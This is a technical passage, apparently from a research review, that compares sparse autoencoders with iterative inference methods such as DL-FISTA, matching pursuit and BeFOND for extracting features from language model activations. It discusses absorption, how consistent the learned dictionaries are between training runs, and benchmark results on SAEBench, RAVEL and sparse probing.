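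The comparison on Pythia starts from a very weak baseline. The encoder's normalised error was 1.5, and an error of 1 typically means that the reconstruction is no better than a constant guess. On the same model, a TopK autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained had an error of only 0.166 on activations scaled to unit length. The layers and training may differ, but an encoder worse than a constant guess was not working properly, so much of the improvement may come from correcting that fault.

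The fall in dead features is also ambiguous. An atom that is never active during training receives little or no learning signal, so it may still point in an almost random direction. A solver can activate such an atom whenever doing so reduces the residual, and the atom then counts as alive even if it has no meaning.

The splitting measure has a similar weakness. The gain from a second feature is small both when the first feature captures the concept and when neither does. Telling these cases apart also requires the score with a single feature. None of the four measures tests whether changing a feature changes the model's output in the expected way.

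The same summary describes a BatchTopK autoencoder that Sun and colleagues refined for different numbers of steps. After 5 steps, its error was 0.477 and its absorption rate was 0.110. After 50 steps, the error had fallen about tenfold to 0.046, but the absorption rate was slightly higher, at 0.121. No features were dead at either point.

### Why lower error need not mean better features

A small example shows how a perfect solver can return a misleading code. Let *g* be a unit-length direction for "starts with S" and *s* a perpendicular one for "short". The word "short" has both properties, so its activation is *g* + *s*. With *g* and *s* as atoms, the code has two weights of 1. Now replace *s* with a merged atom:

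$$m = \frac{g + s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The activation is then √2 times *m*. The reconstruction is still perfect, but L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the sum of absolute weights from 2 to about 1.41. Sparse training therefore pushes the dictionary toward the merged atom, even though "starts with S" is then inactive on a word that starts with S.

*C²R* (2026) proves for two features that, if two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, both the L1 penalty and the TopK rule favour splitting or absorption over separate features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces absorption to this kind of hierarchy, in which one feature implies another, and reports it in every language model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones.

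Replacing the encoder doesn't help here because the error is in the dictionary. Given *g* and *m* as atoms, a solver for the *k*-sparse problem represents "short" with *m* alone, and so does the lasso, though it shrinks the coefficient. A one-pass encoder can do the same by using *g* − *s* as its row for "starts with S", which gives 1 for most words that start with S and 0 for "short".

If absorption is only partial, the solver can do better. Suppose that the specific atom contains half as much of *g* as of *s*:

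$$m' = \frac{0.5\,g + s}{1.12}$$

The exact code for "short" is now 1.12 on *m*′ and 0.5 on *g*. An encoder that sets *g* to zero makes an error, which the lasso corrects if the penalty is below about 0.7. This could explain why refinement reduced absorption in Sun and colleagues' tests. Some absorption may have remained after 50 steps in the BatchTopK case because refinement doesn't change the atoms.

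The example may also help explain DeepMind's finding that autoencoders with a higher L0 had better dictionaries. Merging atoms lets the autoencoder use one fewer active atom, which matters more when L0 is low. Sun and colleagues likewise found that greater sparsity usually made several faults worse.

A solver can also reduce the error by fitting parts of the activation that no feature explains. For a random 512-dimensional residual, the best of 2,048 random atoms removes about 2% of its squared length, and ten well-chosen atoms remove roughly 15%. Having many atoms to choose from produces this gain even if none of them means anything. A solver is better than a one-pass encoder at choosing these atoms because it uses what the earlier atoms left unexplained.

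Better reconstruction can come with lower feature quality, as Nelson and colleagues found on Pythia-160M. They replaced a one-pass encoder with a five-step one based on LISTA and trained the dictionary with it. The squared error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, and the language model predicted text better from the reconstructions. But both the atoms and the codes were less consistent between two training runs. The features were also less useful for removing a misleading cue from a classifier, scoring 0.293 instead of 0.348. Scores were almost equal on a related test of whether removing features affects only the intended concept. Because the dictionary changed along with the encoder, these results do not isolate the effect of inference.

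### Agreement between training runs

Low reconstruction error alone isn't enough reason to trust a dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, supports this with a theoretical analysis of when an autoencoder that reconstructs mixed features also recovers the original ones. It finds that standard autoencoders generally fail to recover them unless the true features are extremely sparse. Otherwise, some features come out too weak and others vanish.

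A practical check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point. If the atoms reflect something in the activations, most of them should reappear. Nelson and colleagues matched the atoms of two runs and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M scored 0.81, whereas random dictionaries of the same size would score about 0.13. But an average can hide large differences between atoms. If four fifths of the atoms reappeared exactly and the rest were random, the score would be about the same, so it makes sense to check each atom separately.

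Agreement between two training runs is necessary for trusting a learned dictionary but not sufficient, because both runs can easily learn the same merged atom if the training objective rewards absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) raises the more basic doubt of whether autoencoders can find a unique and complete list of basic features at all. If they can't, two dictionaries of the same size might agree because they divide features at the same level of detail.

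A solver that replaces the encoder should also produce codes that agree between runs. Nelson and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoders with OMP while keeping the learned dictionaries. They used 4,096 atoms with 40 active, both for Pythia-160M and for synthetic data with random true atoms. Their signed TopK encoder allows negative weights. The table shows approximately how many of the 40 atoms two runs shared for the same activation, converted from their overlap scores.

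| Data and encoder | Average cosine of matched atoms | Shared atoms, encoder | Shared atoms, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.61 | 8 | 12 |
| Synthetic, signed TopK | 0.94 | 26 | 38 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.81 | 23 | 21 |
| Pythia-160M, signed TopK | 0.87 | 31 | 23 |

The synthetic results fit those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. The solver helped only a little when the dictionaries were unreliable, but made the codes almost identical between runs when the dictionaries were good. On Pythia, the solver's codes agreed less than the encoder's, even though the atoms were fairly stable.

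Greedy selection may explain some of this. When two atoms fit an activation almost equally well, a slight difference between dictionaries can change which one OMP picks first, and this affects every later choice. The encoder scores each atom separately, so slight differences affect its codes less. This consistency doesn't make the encoder's codes more accurate, since an encoder that always selected the same 40 atoms would be perfectly consistent. But if OMP's codes depend on the dictionary's random seed, they are hard to interpret as facts about the language model.

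### Checking whether a dictionary determines its codes

The instability on Pythia suggests that the learned atoms overlap too much for the activation to determine which of them are present. Since a full check of restricted isometry is infeasible, Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations of atoms that matter for real activations. For a set *S* of unit-length atoms with Gram matrix *G*, they measure

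$$R(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G^2)}{|S|} - 1$$

This is the total squared overlap of an atom with the rest of the set, averaged over the atoms. It is zero if all the atoms are perpendicular. For each activation, the set is the 2*k* (here 80) atoms that the encoder scores highest, since a solver is most likely to confuse these.

The TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M had an overlap score of 0.183, while 80 random atoms in the same 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. The atoms that compete to explain an activation therefore overlap considerably more than random ones would. When Nelson and colleagues penalized this overlap while training the signed TopK autoencoder, its score fell from 0.183 to 0.114. The number of atoms that OMP shared between runs rose from about 23 to 26, even though the dictionaries agreed slightly less. This supports the view that overlap was part of the problem.

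Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms, under three conditions. Both autoencoders must reconstruct almost every activation with very little error, their atoms must nearly preserve lengths for any pair of supports that occurs in the data, and the supports and weights must be varied enough.

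Real activations don't meet these conditions. The guaranteed match becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the autoencoders on Pythia still had errors of 0.15 to 0.18. The theorem also requires that, for every atom, two activations can share only that atom. Features in a hierarchy violate this requirement. For example, any two activations that contain "short" also share "starts with S", so the correct code doesn't meet it. A dictionary that has absorbed the general feature can meet the requirement, so meeting it would not rule out absorption.

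These checks use only activations and dictionaries, so they can't establish that the language model uses the atoms. An intervention could test this for atoms that only one method selects. For an atom that only the solver selects, an experimenter can subtract its contribution from the activation and see whether the model's output changes as expected from the atom's label. Repeating this for atoms that only the encoder selects would show which method's additional atoms have the expected effects more often.

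## Dictionaries trained together with iterative inference

If a better solver can't make up for a poor dictionary, one natural step is to use the solver during training too, so that the atoms are fitted to more accurate codes. On synthetic data, this has produced much better dictionaries than standard autoencoder training, at least up to a certain size. But every such method also changes how the dictionary is learned, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from inference.

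### How inference errors spoil a dictionary

Dictionary learning fits atoms to codes that some inference method has already produced. Suppose that the activations are exactly *x* = *Dz*, but the method outputs *ẑ* instead of *z*. The dictionary that best reconstructs the activations from these codes is

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[x\hat z^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat z\hat z^\top]^{-1} = D\;\mathbb{E}[z\hat z^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat z\hat z^\top]^{-1}$$

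where the averages run over many activations. If the codes are right, the two averages cancel and the fit returns the true dictionary. If they are wrong, each fitted atom is generally a mixture of true atoms.

Atoms A and B from the earlier example, which have an inner product of 0.6, show how large the effect can be. Suppose every activation contains either A or B alone, with weight 1. An encoder that projects onto the atoms outputs (1, 0.6) for A and (0.6, 1) for B. The best fit to these codes replaces A with a multiple of A − 0.6B, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the true atom. The reconstruction error is then zero, even though the learned atom is wrong. A sparsity penalty discourages these codes, since each uses two atoms where one would do. An encoder with trained rows could also avoid the problem in this small case, but not in a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions.

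Training changes an atom only on activations where the atom's inferred weight is above zero, so if the encoder keeps missing a weak feature, training doesn't correct the matching atom. If the encoder instead activates that atom for other features, training pulls it toward them.

A solver doesn't remove the difficulty, because the current dictionary limits the quality of its codes. Early in training the atoms are nearly random, so even exact lasso solutions give the wrong codes. Training can then settle on a poor dictionary, because updates based on those codes reinforce it.

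### Alternating FISTA and dictionary updates

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the classical alternating procedure with FISTA as its solver, which they call DL-FISTA. It has no encoder. Each round solves for the codes and then updates the atoms, keeping their lengths at 1 or less.

This worked well for small dictionaries on the paper's synthetic data, with 10 active features and 5,000 training activations. With 100 features, the learned atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true atoms. With up to 500 features, a classifier on the codes was about 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a classifier on the raw activations. The paper gives the limit for success as 500 features in one place and 1,000 in another.

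Beyond that, DL-FISTA failed. With 5,000 features, its average atom cosine was about 0.25, no better than chance, and its MCC was similar to the autoencoders'. With 10,000 features, its MCC was about 0.3. Even then, its scores on familiar and new combinations stayed close, as expected if the atoms were wrong but inference did not depend on the training combinations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the main obstacle at scale, but their results suggest that at least part of the failure comes from too little training data. With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 activations raised DL-FISTA's MCC from about 0.5 to 0.98. Each feature then appeared about 100 times instead of about 10. In the scaling test, where the training set stayed at 5,000 activations, a typical feature appeared 100 times with 500 features, 50 times with 1,000, and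 only 5 to 10 times with 5,000 or more. The method therefore failed at roughly the feature counts where each feature had few examples. More data might not be enough at 5,000 features, since the search is also harder there, but the test can't separate the two causes because it kept the training set at a fixed size.

Data does not explain the autoencoders' failure in the same way, because their scores had stayed low even with 100,000 activations.

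A further test started DL-FISTA from an autoencoder's dictionary instead of a random one. With 100 features and a TopK dictionary, the MCC on new combinations was 0.87 before any update and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. From a random dictionary, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Dictionaries from ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders saved 20 to 50 rounds. All starting points led to the same final score, so the autoencoders' atoms were roughly right and further training with a solver could correct them. With 5,000 features or more, the head start disappeared.

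This comparison is useful evidence about training, because the starting atoms are the same and only the later procedure differs. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of inference, since DL-FISTA also updates the atoms by a different rule. The result suggests training an autoencoder first and then refining its dictionary with a solver, though it's less certain that this works on a language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran DL-FISTA on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 atoms and found small gains in sparse probing, but they couldn't check whether the dictionary was correct because the true atoms are unknown.

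### Matching pursuit autoencoders

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit as its encoder. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe it, the encoder runs for a fixed number of steps, and training then backpropagates the reconstruction error through the whole sequence of subtractions. Each atom's update therefore reflects its effect on later selections as well as on the final error.

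Costa and colleagues designed the method for features in a hierarchy, such as "animal" above "dog" and "wolf". They argue that features on different levels have nearly perpendicular directions, while features on the same level can overlap. An ordinary encoder scores "wolf" highly on an activation that contains "animal" and "dog", because "wolf" overlaps with "dog". Matching pursuit subtracts "dog" before it scores "wolf" again. Costa and colleagues found that this sequential encoder could capture such features faithfully, while existing autoencoders could not. It also tends to select a dominant general feature first and finer ones later, so stopping after fewer steps gives a coarser description from the same trained model.

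Subtraction alone doesn't prevent absorption. Training for low error in a fixed number of steps favors merging "short" and "starts with S" into one atom, because that saves a step.

Matching pursuit fixes weights too early, which can also distort the dictionary. Suppose an activation contains A with weight 1 and B with weight 0.5, and their inner product is again 0.6. The first step gives A a weight of 1.3 because it counts part of B toward A. The second step gives B a weight of only 0.32. About 3% of the activation's squared length remains unexplained although both atoms are correct, and in the non-negative version no later step can reduce A's weight. Training can reduce this error by making the two atoms more nearly perpendicular, which moves them away from their correct directions.

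Vafaii and colleagues tested this autoencoder on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. They gave each method 4,096 atoms for 16,384 true features and varied the number of dimensions, because fewer dimensions make the features overlap more. Their main score is an MCC computed on atoms instead of codes, so it is essentially the atom cosine.

In 768 dimensions, matching pursuit scored 0.71, slightly below a JumpReLU autoencoder at 0.74. In 256 dimensions, it still scored 0.68, while JumpReLU fell to 0.56 and BatchTopK to 0.49. Explaining away should produce this pattern, because it should help little when features barely overlap but a lot when they overlap heavily. However, some of JumpReLU's drop may have come from dead atoms, since about 1,200 of its 4,096 atoms were never active in 256 dimensions. Matching pursuit had no dead atoms.

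### Dictionaries made of stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) use activations themselves as dictionary atoms instead of training the atoms. Their method, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (ITDA), goes through a set of activations and uses matching pursuit to reconstruct each one from the dictionary built so far. If the reconstruction is poor, ITDA adds that activation to the dictionary as a new atom.

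ITDA matched the reconstruction quality of autoencoders on some language models but was usually somewhat worse. This is still surprisingly good for a dictionary whose atoms are stored activations rather than learned directions. If activations are sums of several features, then so is each atom, and an atom that contains ten perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them. With a good solver, a dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations quite well even when none of its atoms is close to a single feature.

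Stored atoms have a practical advantage over an autoencoder's atoms because each comes from a known token in a known text. Two models run on the same text can therefore have directly comparable dictionaries.

### BeFOND: inference

The most detailed evidence comes from Vafaii and colleagues, who built an encoder-free model called BeFOND. It treats each atom as present or absent and infers the probability *r*ᵢ that atom *i* is present. The algorithm works with the log-odds *u*ᵢ and, when the noise has unit variance, changes them according to

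$$\dot u_i = d_i^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \ne i}(d_i^\top d_j)\,r_j - \beta\,(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}}), \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_i}}$$

The first term is the feedforward drive, the same inner product that a simple encoder computes. The second is a fixed penalty that offsets the atom's length. The summation is the competition term, which lowers an atom's log-odds when overlapping atoms are probably present. The last term pulls the log-odds back toward a reference value, which starts as the atom's learned prior. The equation closely resembles LCA, with a smooth probability in place of a soft threshold.

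For example, suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.6, and each has a length of 4 in units of the noise and a prior probability of 10%. If the activation is exactly A and β is 1, the drive alone would raise B's probability to 35%. With competition, A's probability rises to almost 100%, and B's then falls to almost 0%.

In the benchmark runs, BeFOND resets the reference after each step to the log-odds it has just reached, so the prior counts only once while the same activation counts as evidence at every step. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ordinary Bayesian updating on a single observation. Their proof about iterative inference assumes a fixed prior, so it doesn't directly cover these runs.

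Because features are binary, each atom's length must represent the strength of its feature. A code can represent degrees of confidence that a feature is present, but it has no separate value for the feature's strength. This limits reconstruction but matters less for testing whether a feature is present.

### BeFOND: learning rare features

BeFOND's dictionary update addresses the slow learning of rare features, a separate problem from overlap. An ordinary gradient step changes an atom only when the atom is active, so the average step is proportional to ρ for a feature that appears in a fraction ρ of activations and does not interact with others. SynthSAEBench feature frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%, so the atoms for the rarest features would approach their correct directions 800 times more slowly than those for the most common ones.

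Vafaii and colleagues correct for this with the update

$$\dot D = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x r^\top] - D E\big)\,E_p^{-1}$$

The bracket is the ordinary gradient step. *E* gives how often atoms are active, alone and in pairs, according to the inferred probabilities, and *E*ₚ gives the same according to the reference probabilities. For a single isolated feature, both are close to ρ. Dividing by *E*ₚ then cancels the factor of ρ, so rare and common atoms learn at the same rate. This is a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions instead of how far it moves the parameters.

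They prove that the compensation is exact if *E* and *E*ₚ are equal and the codes stay fixed during the update. Neither condition holds throughout a real training run. Adam, the optimiser that most autoencoders use, also compensates for frequency, but only partly. They show that, under similar simplifying assumptions, Adam would still leave a ratio of at least the square root of 800, about 28, between the fastest and slowest rates.

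With equal rates, updates to the rarest features are no longer small, but they remain noisy because each of these features appears about once in a batch of 2,048 activations.

An experiment supports this rule. The full BeFOND method reached an atom cosine of 0.50 after 1,000 updates, more than two versions with ordinary gradient learning reached after 100,000. One of those versions used the same kind of inference as BeFOND and differed mainly in how it updated the dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so other settings differed too, but good inference was clearly not enough without a good learning rule.

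### Removing the competition

To test explaining away directly, Vafaii and colleagues removed the competition term during training and inference while keeping the learning rate, β and atom length the same. The loss grew as features overlapped more. In 256 dimensions, the atom cosine was 0.28 with no interaction between atoms and 0.69 when overlapping atoms could suppress one another. A version in which atoms could only excite one another also scored 0.28 and activated nearly the whole dictionary.

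This is strong evidence that BeFOND needs competition to learn good atoms, but it overstates the advantage over a trained encoder. Without competition, BeFOND did much worse than a BatchTopK autoencoder, which scored 0.49 in the same number of dimensions. A trained encoder's rows can cancel some interference, but BeFOND without competition cannot, because it scores every activation with the atoms themselves.

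### Results with one atom for every true feature

In a larger test, each method had 16,384 atoms for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 200 million training examples. The F1 scores measure how well each true feature's matched atom detects it, averaged over all features or over the rarest quarter. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, in which the first atoms must also reconstruct the input well on their own. "Modified" marks one-pass autoencoders with a new choice of L0 and extra measures to prevent dead atoms.

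| Method | Atom cosine | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
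| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 |

BeFOND had the best score on every measure. Its margin over the plain autoencoders was very large, but much of it came from dead atoms. Nearly half of the plain JumpReLU dictionary was never active. Once Vafaii and colleagues fixed that, the same design, with an ordinary one-pass encoder, came within 0.04 of BeFOND's atom cosine and overtook matching pursuit. Most of the improvement in atoms over plain autoencoders therefore did not require iterative inference.

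The gap in detection is larger. The modified JumpReLU autoencoder had an F1 of 0.85 over all features and 0.73 over the rarest quarter, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for BeFOND. Rare features are especially hard for a one-pass encoder to detect, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are true appearances. L0 ranged from about 30 for matching pursuit to 54 for the mean-field model. BeFOND averaged 36 active atoms and the modified JumpReLU autoencoder 40, so the number of atoms explains little of the difference between those two.

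### Changing one attribute of a language model's activation

SynthSAEBench can't establish whether BeFOND finds features that a language model uses, so Vafaii and colleagues used RAVEL, a benchmark of interventions on an entity's attributes. For example, an experimenter might try to change the country that the model associates with a city without changing the language it associates with that city. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, the isolation score measures how well the others stay the same, and the overall score is their average.

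The models were trained on layer 12 activations of Gemma-2-2B from the same 50 million tokens, rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. The table gives the overall scores. The one-pass column shows the better of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka scores.

| Atoms | BeFOND | Best one-pass model | Mean-field with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.696 |
| 65,536 | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
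| 131,072 | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.734 |
| 524,288 | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.685 |

BeFOND scored highest at every dictionary size, and its lead grew as the dictionary got larger. At the largest size, it was better than BatchTopK at both changing the intended attribute (0.800 compared with 0.719) and preserving the others (0.854 compared with 0.776). It also beat the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which Google DeepMind trained on far more data. The best Gemma Scope autoencoder with 524,288 atoms scored 0.756.

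Vafaii and colleagues didn't match L0 in this comparison. For the one-pass models, they used the L0 that gave the best RAVEL score among those they tested, which favours those models. The result is still among the best evidence for a system with iterative inference on a real language model, because RAVEL tests the effect of changing features and not just how well they reconstruct an activation.

### How much of the gain comes from inference

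The mean-field model in both tables is the most informative control because, like BeFOND, it infers probabilities iteratively, with 20 steps per activation, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. On Gemma it scored below the one-pass models at every dictionary size. On SynthSAEBench it did much better than the plain one-pass autoencoders, but its atoms were worse than those of the modified ones. Solving for each code separately is therefore not enough to explain BeFOND's results, which seem to depend heavily on the dictionary update or on details of BeFOND's inference that the control lacks.

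The control is not exact. During training on Gemma, BeFOND used a random number of steps that averaged 16 and could reach 100, instead of a fixed 20. The mean-field model also needed limits on its gradients and a rule for skipping bad batches, and its RAVEL score with 524,288 atoms varied far more between training runs than any other model's, so some of its poor performance may reflect unstable training. A more direct test would be to freeze BeFOND's dictionary, train a one-pass encoder on it and compare the encoder's codes with BeFOND's.

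The synthetic results allow a rough version of that comparison, because some pairs of methods ended with similar atoms. Matching pursuit and the modified BatchTopK autoencoder both had an atom cosine of 0.81, but F1 was 0.78 for matching pursuit and 0.68 for the autoencoder. The mean-field model detected features as well as the modified JumpReLU autoencoder, despite having worse atoms. Both cases suggest that iteration improves the codes for a given quality of dictionary. The result for the modified Matryoshka autoencoder weakens this evidence somewhat, because it had a higher F1 than matching pursuit with only slightly better atoms. Differences between one-pass designs can be as large as the effect of iterating.

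A comparison on GPT-2 is less favourable to iterative methods. O'Neill and colleagues trained a standard autoencoder, an autoencoder with a multilayer encoder and an iterative sparse coding model, each with its own dictionary. They then automatically rated each feature by how well a written description predicted when it would be active. The median F1 was about 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and the iterative model, and 0.83 for the multilayer encoder. They caution that tuning may have affected the results. Taken at face value, the comparison favours a more flexible encoder that still runs in one pass. But a feature can be easy to describe and still be wrong. For example, an atom that merges "short" with "starts with S" is active on one word and has a very simple description.

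Vafaii and colleagues ran BeFOND with 1 to 40 inference steps and found that RAVEL scores generally rose with more steps, whereas sparse probing scores peaked within the first few. This comparison comes closest to isolating inference on a real model. The dictionary stayed fixed and only the code changed, so the rise in RAVEL must come from inference. Iteration may not beat a trained encoder by the same amount, because BeFOND after one step has scored activations with its atoms but has had little chance to correct for their overlap.

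## Results on sparse probing benchmarks

Sparse probing tests codes computed from real language models' activations, using texts that people have labelled by topic, language or sentiment. The results give iterative inference only modest support. Two systems that use it, DL-FISTA and BeFOND, scored slightly higher than one-pass autoencoders, but matching pursuit autoencoders, which are also iterative, scored lower. When researchers kept the dictionary fixed, extra inference hardly changed the scores.

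### How SAEBench runs the test

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests of autoencoders, including sparse probing and RAVEL, into one benchmark and uses it to compare more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs.

The probing texts come from five collections: biographies labelled by profession, Amazon reviews by product category and sentiment, European Parliament documents by language, GitHub files by programming language, and AG News articles by topic. Karvonen and colleagues turn these into 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. At least a fifth of the texts are positive examples. They skip the first 150 characters of each GitHub file because many files begin with a licence notice that could reveal the answer.

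The procedure for each task has four steps:

1. Run the language model on each text and compute a code for every token, leaving out padding and other special tokens.
2. Average the codes over the tokens, which gives one list of weights per text.
3. For each feature, compare its average weight on positive and negative training texts, and keep the *k* features with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression on those *k* numbers and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

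Karvonen and colleagues use *k* = 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on 1, because a concept is easiest to interpret when a single feature captures it. With *k* = 1, the classifier is a cutoff on one number.

As a baseline, they applied the same procedure to single entries of the activation vector instead of features. This gave an accuracy of 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and every autoencoder they tested did significantly better. But the autoencoders' scores were close together, so the test distinguished poorly between designs, dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity. They also cite an earlier team that found its probing metric "quite noisy" even with 61 tasks. Because many of the benchmark's scores depend on sparsity, they advise comparing methods at several values of L0 between 20 and 200.

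Averaging over tokens may hide some of the errors that a solver corrects. For example, interference may make an encoder activate an absent atom on some tokens. If these errors were independent across tokens, averaging over 128 tokens would reduce their standard deviation by a factor of about 11. Any part of the error that is the same for every text has no effect, because the classifier can shift its cutoff. A solver that removes the errors on each token would then improve the classifier little.

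The rule for choosing features is also sensitive to their scale. For example, one feature might average 5 on positive texts and 4 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 3, while another averages 0.6 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The rule picks the first because its averages differ by 1, while the second's differ by 0.5. With normally distributed weights and equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the best cutoff on the first feature classifies about 57% of texts correctly, compared with 89% for the second. Two methods whose features contain the same information can therefore get different scores if they scale those features differently.

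### Probing the whole code

Some papers use "sparse probing" to mean a different test, in which the classifier can use every feature in the code. This test measures whether the code as a whole contains information about the concept, but not whether the concept has a feature of its own.

A short calculation shows how little this second test demands of a dictionary. Let *x̄*, *z̄* and ε̄ be the averages over a text's tokens of the activation, the code and the part of the activation that the code leaves unexplained. A linear probe on the raw activations computes *w*ᵀ*x̄* for some weights *w*. Since *x̄* = *Dz̄* + ε̄, apart from a constant,

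$$w^\top \bar x = (D^\top w)^\top \bar z + w^\top \bar\varepsilon$$

A probe on the code with weights *D*ᵀ*w* therefore gives the same result as the raw probe, except for the contribution of the part of the activation that the code doesn't reconstruct. This holds for any dictionary and inference method. Even random atoms would work if the code used enough of them to reconstruct the activation well.

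A linear probe can still do better on codes than on raw activations, because a code is a nonlinear function of the activation. The average code reflects how often and how strongly each feature was active across the text, which a linear probe may be unable to recover from the average activation. But a probe on codes can also overfit more easily, because it has more weights. With a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, it must fit 16,384 weights from 4,000 training texts, compared with 2,304 weights for raw activations of Gemma-2-2B.

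### No consistent advantage over raw activations

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder codes have no consistent advantage over raw activations. Later evaluations draw on their collection of more than 100 tasks, which vary greatly in difficulty. On one task, all nine scores in their results are above 0.99. On another, from the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, the scores range from 0.55 to 0.86.

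Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that autoencoder codes do badly, especially on test data that differ from the training data, because a trained encoder has replaced proper sparse inference. If so, this result isn't evidence against superposition or sparse coding, and codes from a solver should do better than both autoencoder codes and raw activations.

The results on at least some of the tasks have a simpler explanation. A language model probably represents topics, languages and sentiment strongly because they are common concepts, so a linear probe may already detect them almost as well as any method could. A better code, whether from an encoder or a solver, could then improve detection only slightly.

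The finding is also weak evidence about whether the features are meaningful. Someone who already has labels for a concept can train a probe on the raw activations and doesn't need a dictionary. Dictionaries are mainly useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled, and for that purpose it matters more whether one feature matches one concept than whether the whole code predicts a label.

### DL-FISTA on Pythia and Gemma

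Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested their prediction with probes on whole codes from DL-FISTA, which alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates. They used eight sets of texts from SAEBench, with the biographies split into three sets of professions and the reviews into product categories and sentiment.

The Pythia-70M experiment used activations from layer 4 and dictionaries of 2,048 atoms trained on 50,000 tokens. DL-FISTA ran 100 FISTA steps per activation during training and 200 at test time. Its accuracy, averaged over the eight sets and three training seeds, was 92.38%. The autoencoder and the probe on raw activations both scored 92.21%.

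Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe this lead as small but consistent across seeds. It amounts to fewer than two texts per thousand, which is about as large as the raw probe's standard deviation across seeds, 0.16 percentage points.

For Gemma-2-2B, they used layer 12 and 16,384 atoms, again with three seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent and DL-FISTA's lead in percentage points:

| Texts | DL-FISTA | TopK autoencoder | Raw activations | Lead over autoencoder | Lead over raw |
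|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 96.96 | 95.71 | 96.86 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Biographies, set 2 | 95.53 | 93.55 | 95.28 | 1.98 | 0.25 |
| Biographies, set 3 | 93.47 | 92.21 | 93.11 | 1.26 | 0.36 |
| Reviews, product category | 91.89 | 89.65 | 91.55 | 2.24 | 0.34 |
| Reviews, sentiment | 96.97 | 95.45 | 96.80 | 1.52 | 0.17 |
| GitHub | 96.71 | 96.33 | 96.83 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| AG News | 94.93 | 94.62 | 94.55 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
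| European Parliament | 99.87 | 99.50 | 99.94 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Mean | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 | 1.16 | 0.17 |

DL-FISTA was more accurate than the autoencoder on all eight datasets, and its average lead is far larger than the variation between seeds. Nearly nine tenths of the total gain comes from the biographies and reviews. DL-FISTA made about a fifth fewer errors, misclassifying 4.21% of texts compared with the autoencoder's 5.37%.

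DL-FISTA's lead over raw activations is much less certain. It was ahead on six of the eight sets, but by less than two standard errors each time. The average lead is about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence with only three seeds.

The raw probe uses no dictionary, yet it beat the autoencoder by 0.99 points, which is most of DL-FISTA's advantage. The autoencoder's code seems to have lost some label information that DL-FISTA's code preserved. By the calculation above, a method can preserve this information just by reconstructing the activations more fully, so the result doesn't show that DL-FISTA's individual features are closer to the concepts.

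### Limits of the DL-FISTA comparison

DL-FISTA and the autoencoder each learned their own dictionary, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better inference from the effect of better atoms. Probing FISTA codes computed with the autoencoder's dictionary would have helped to separate them.

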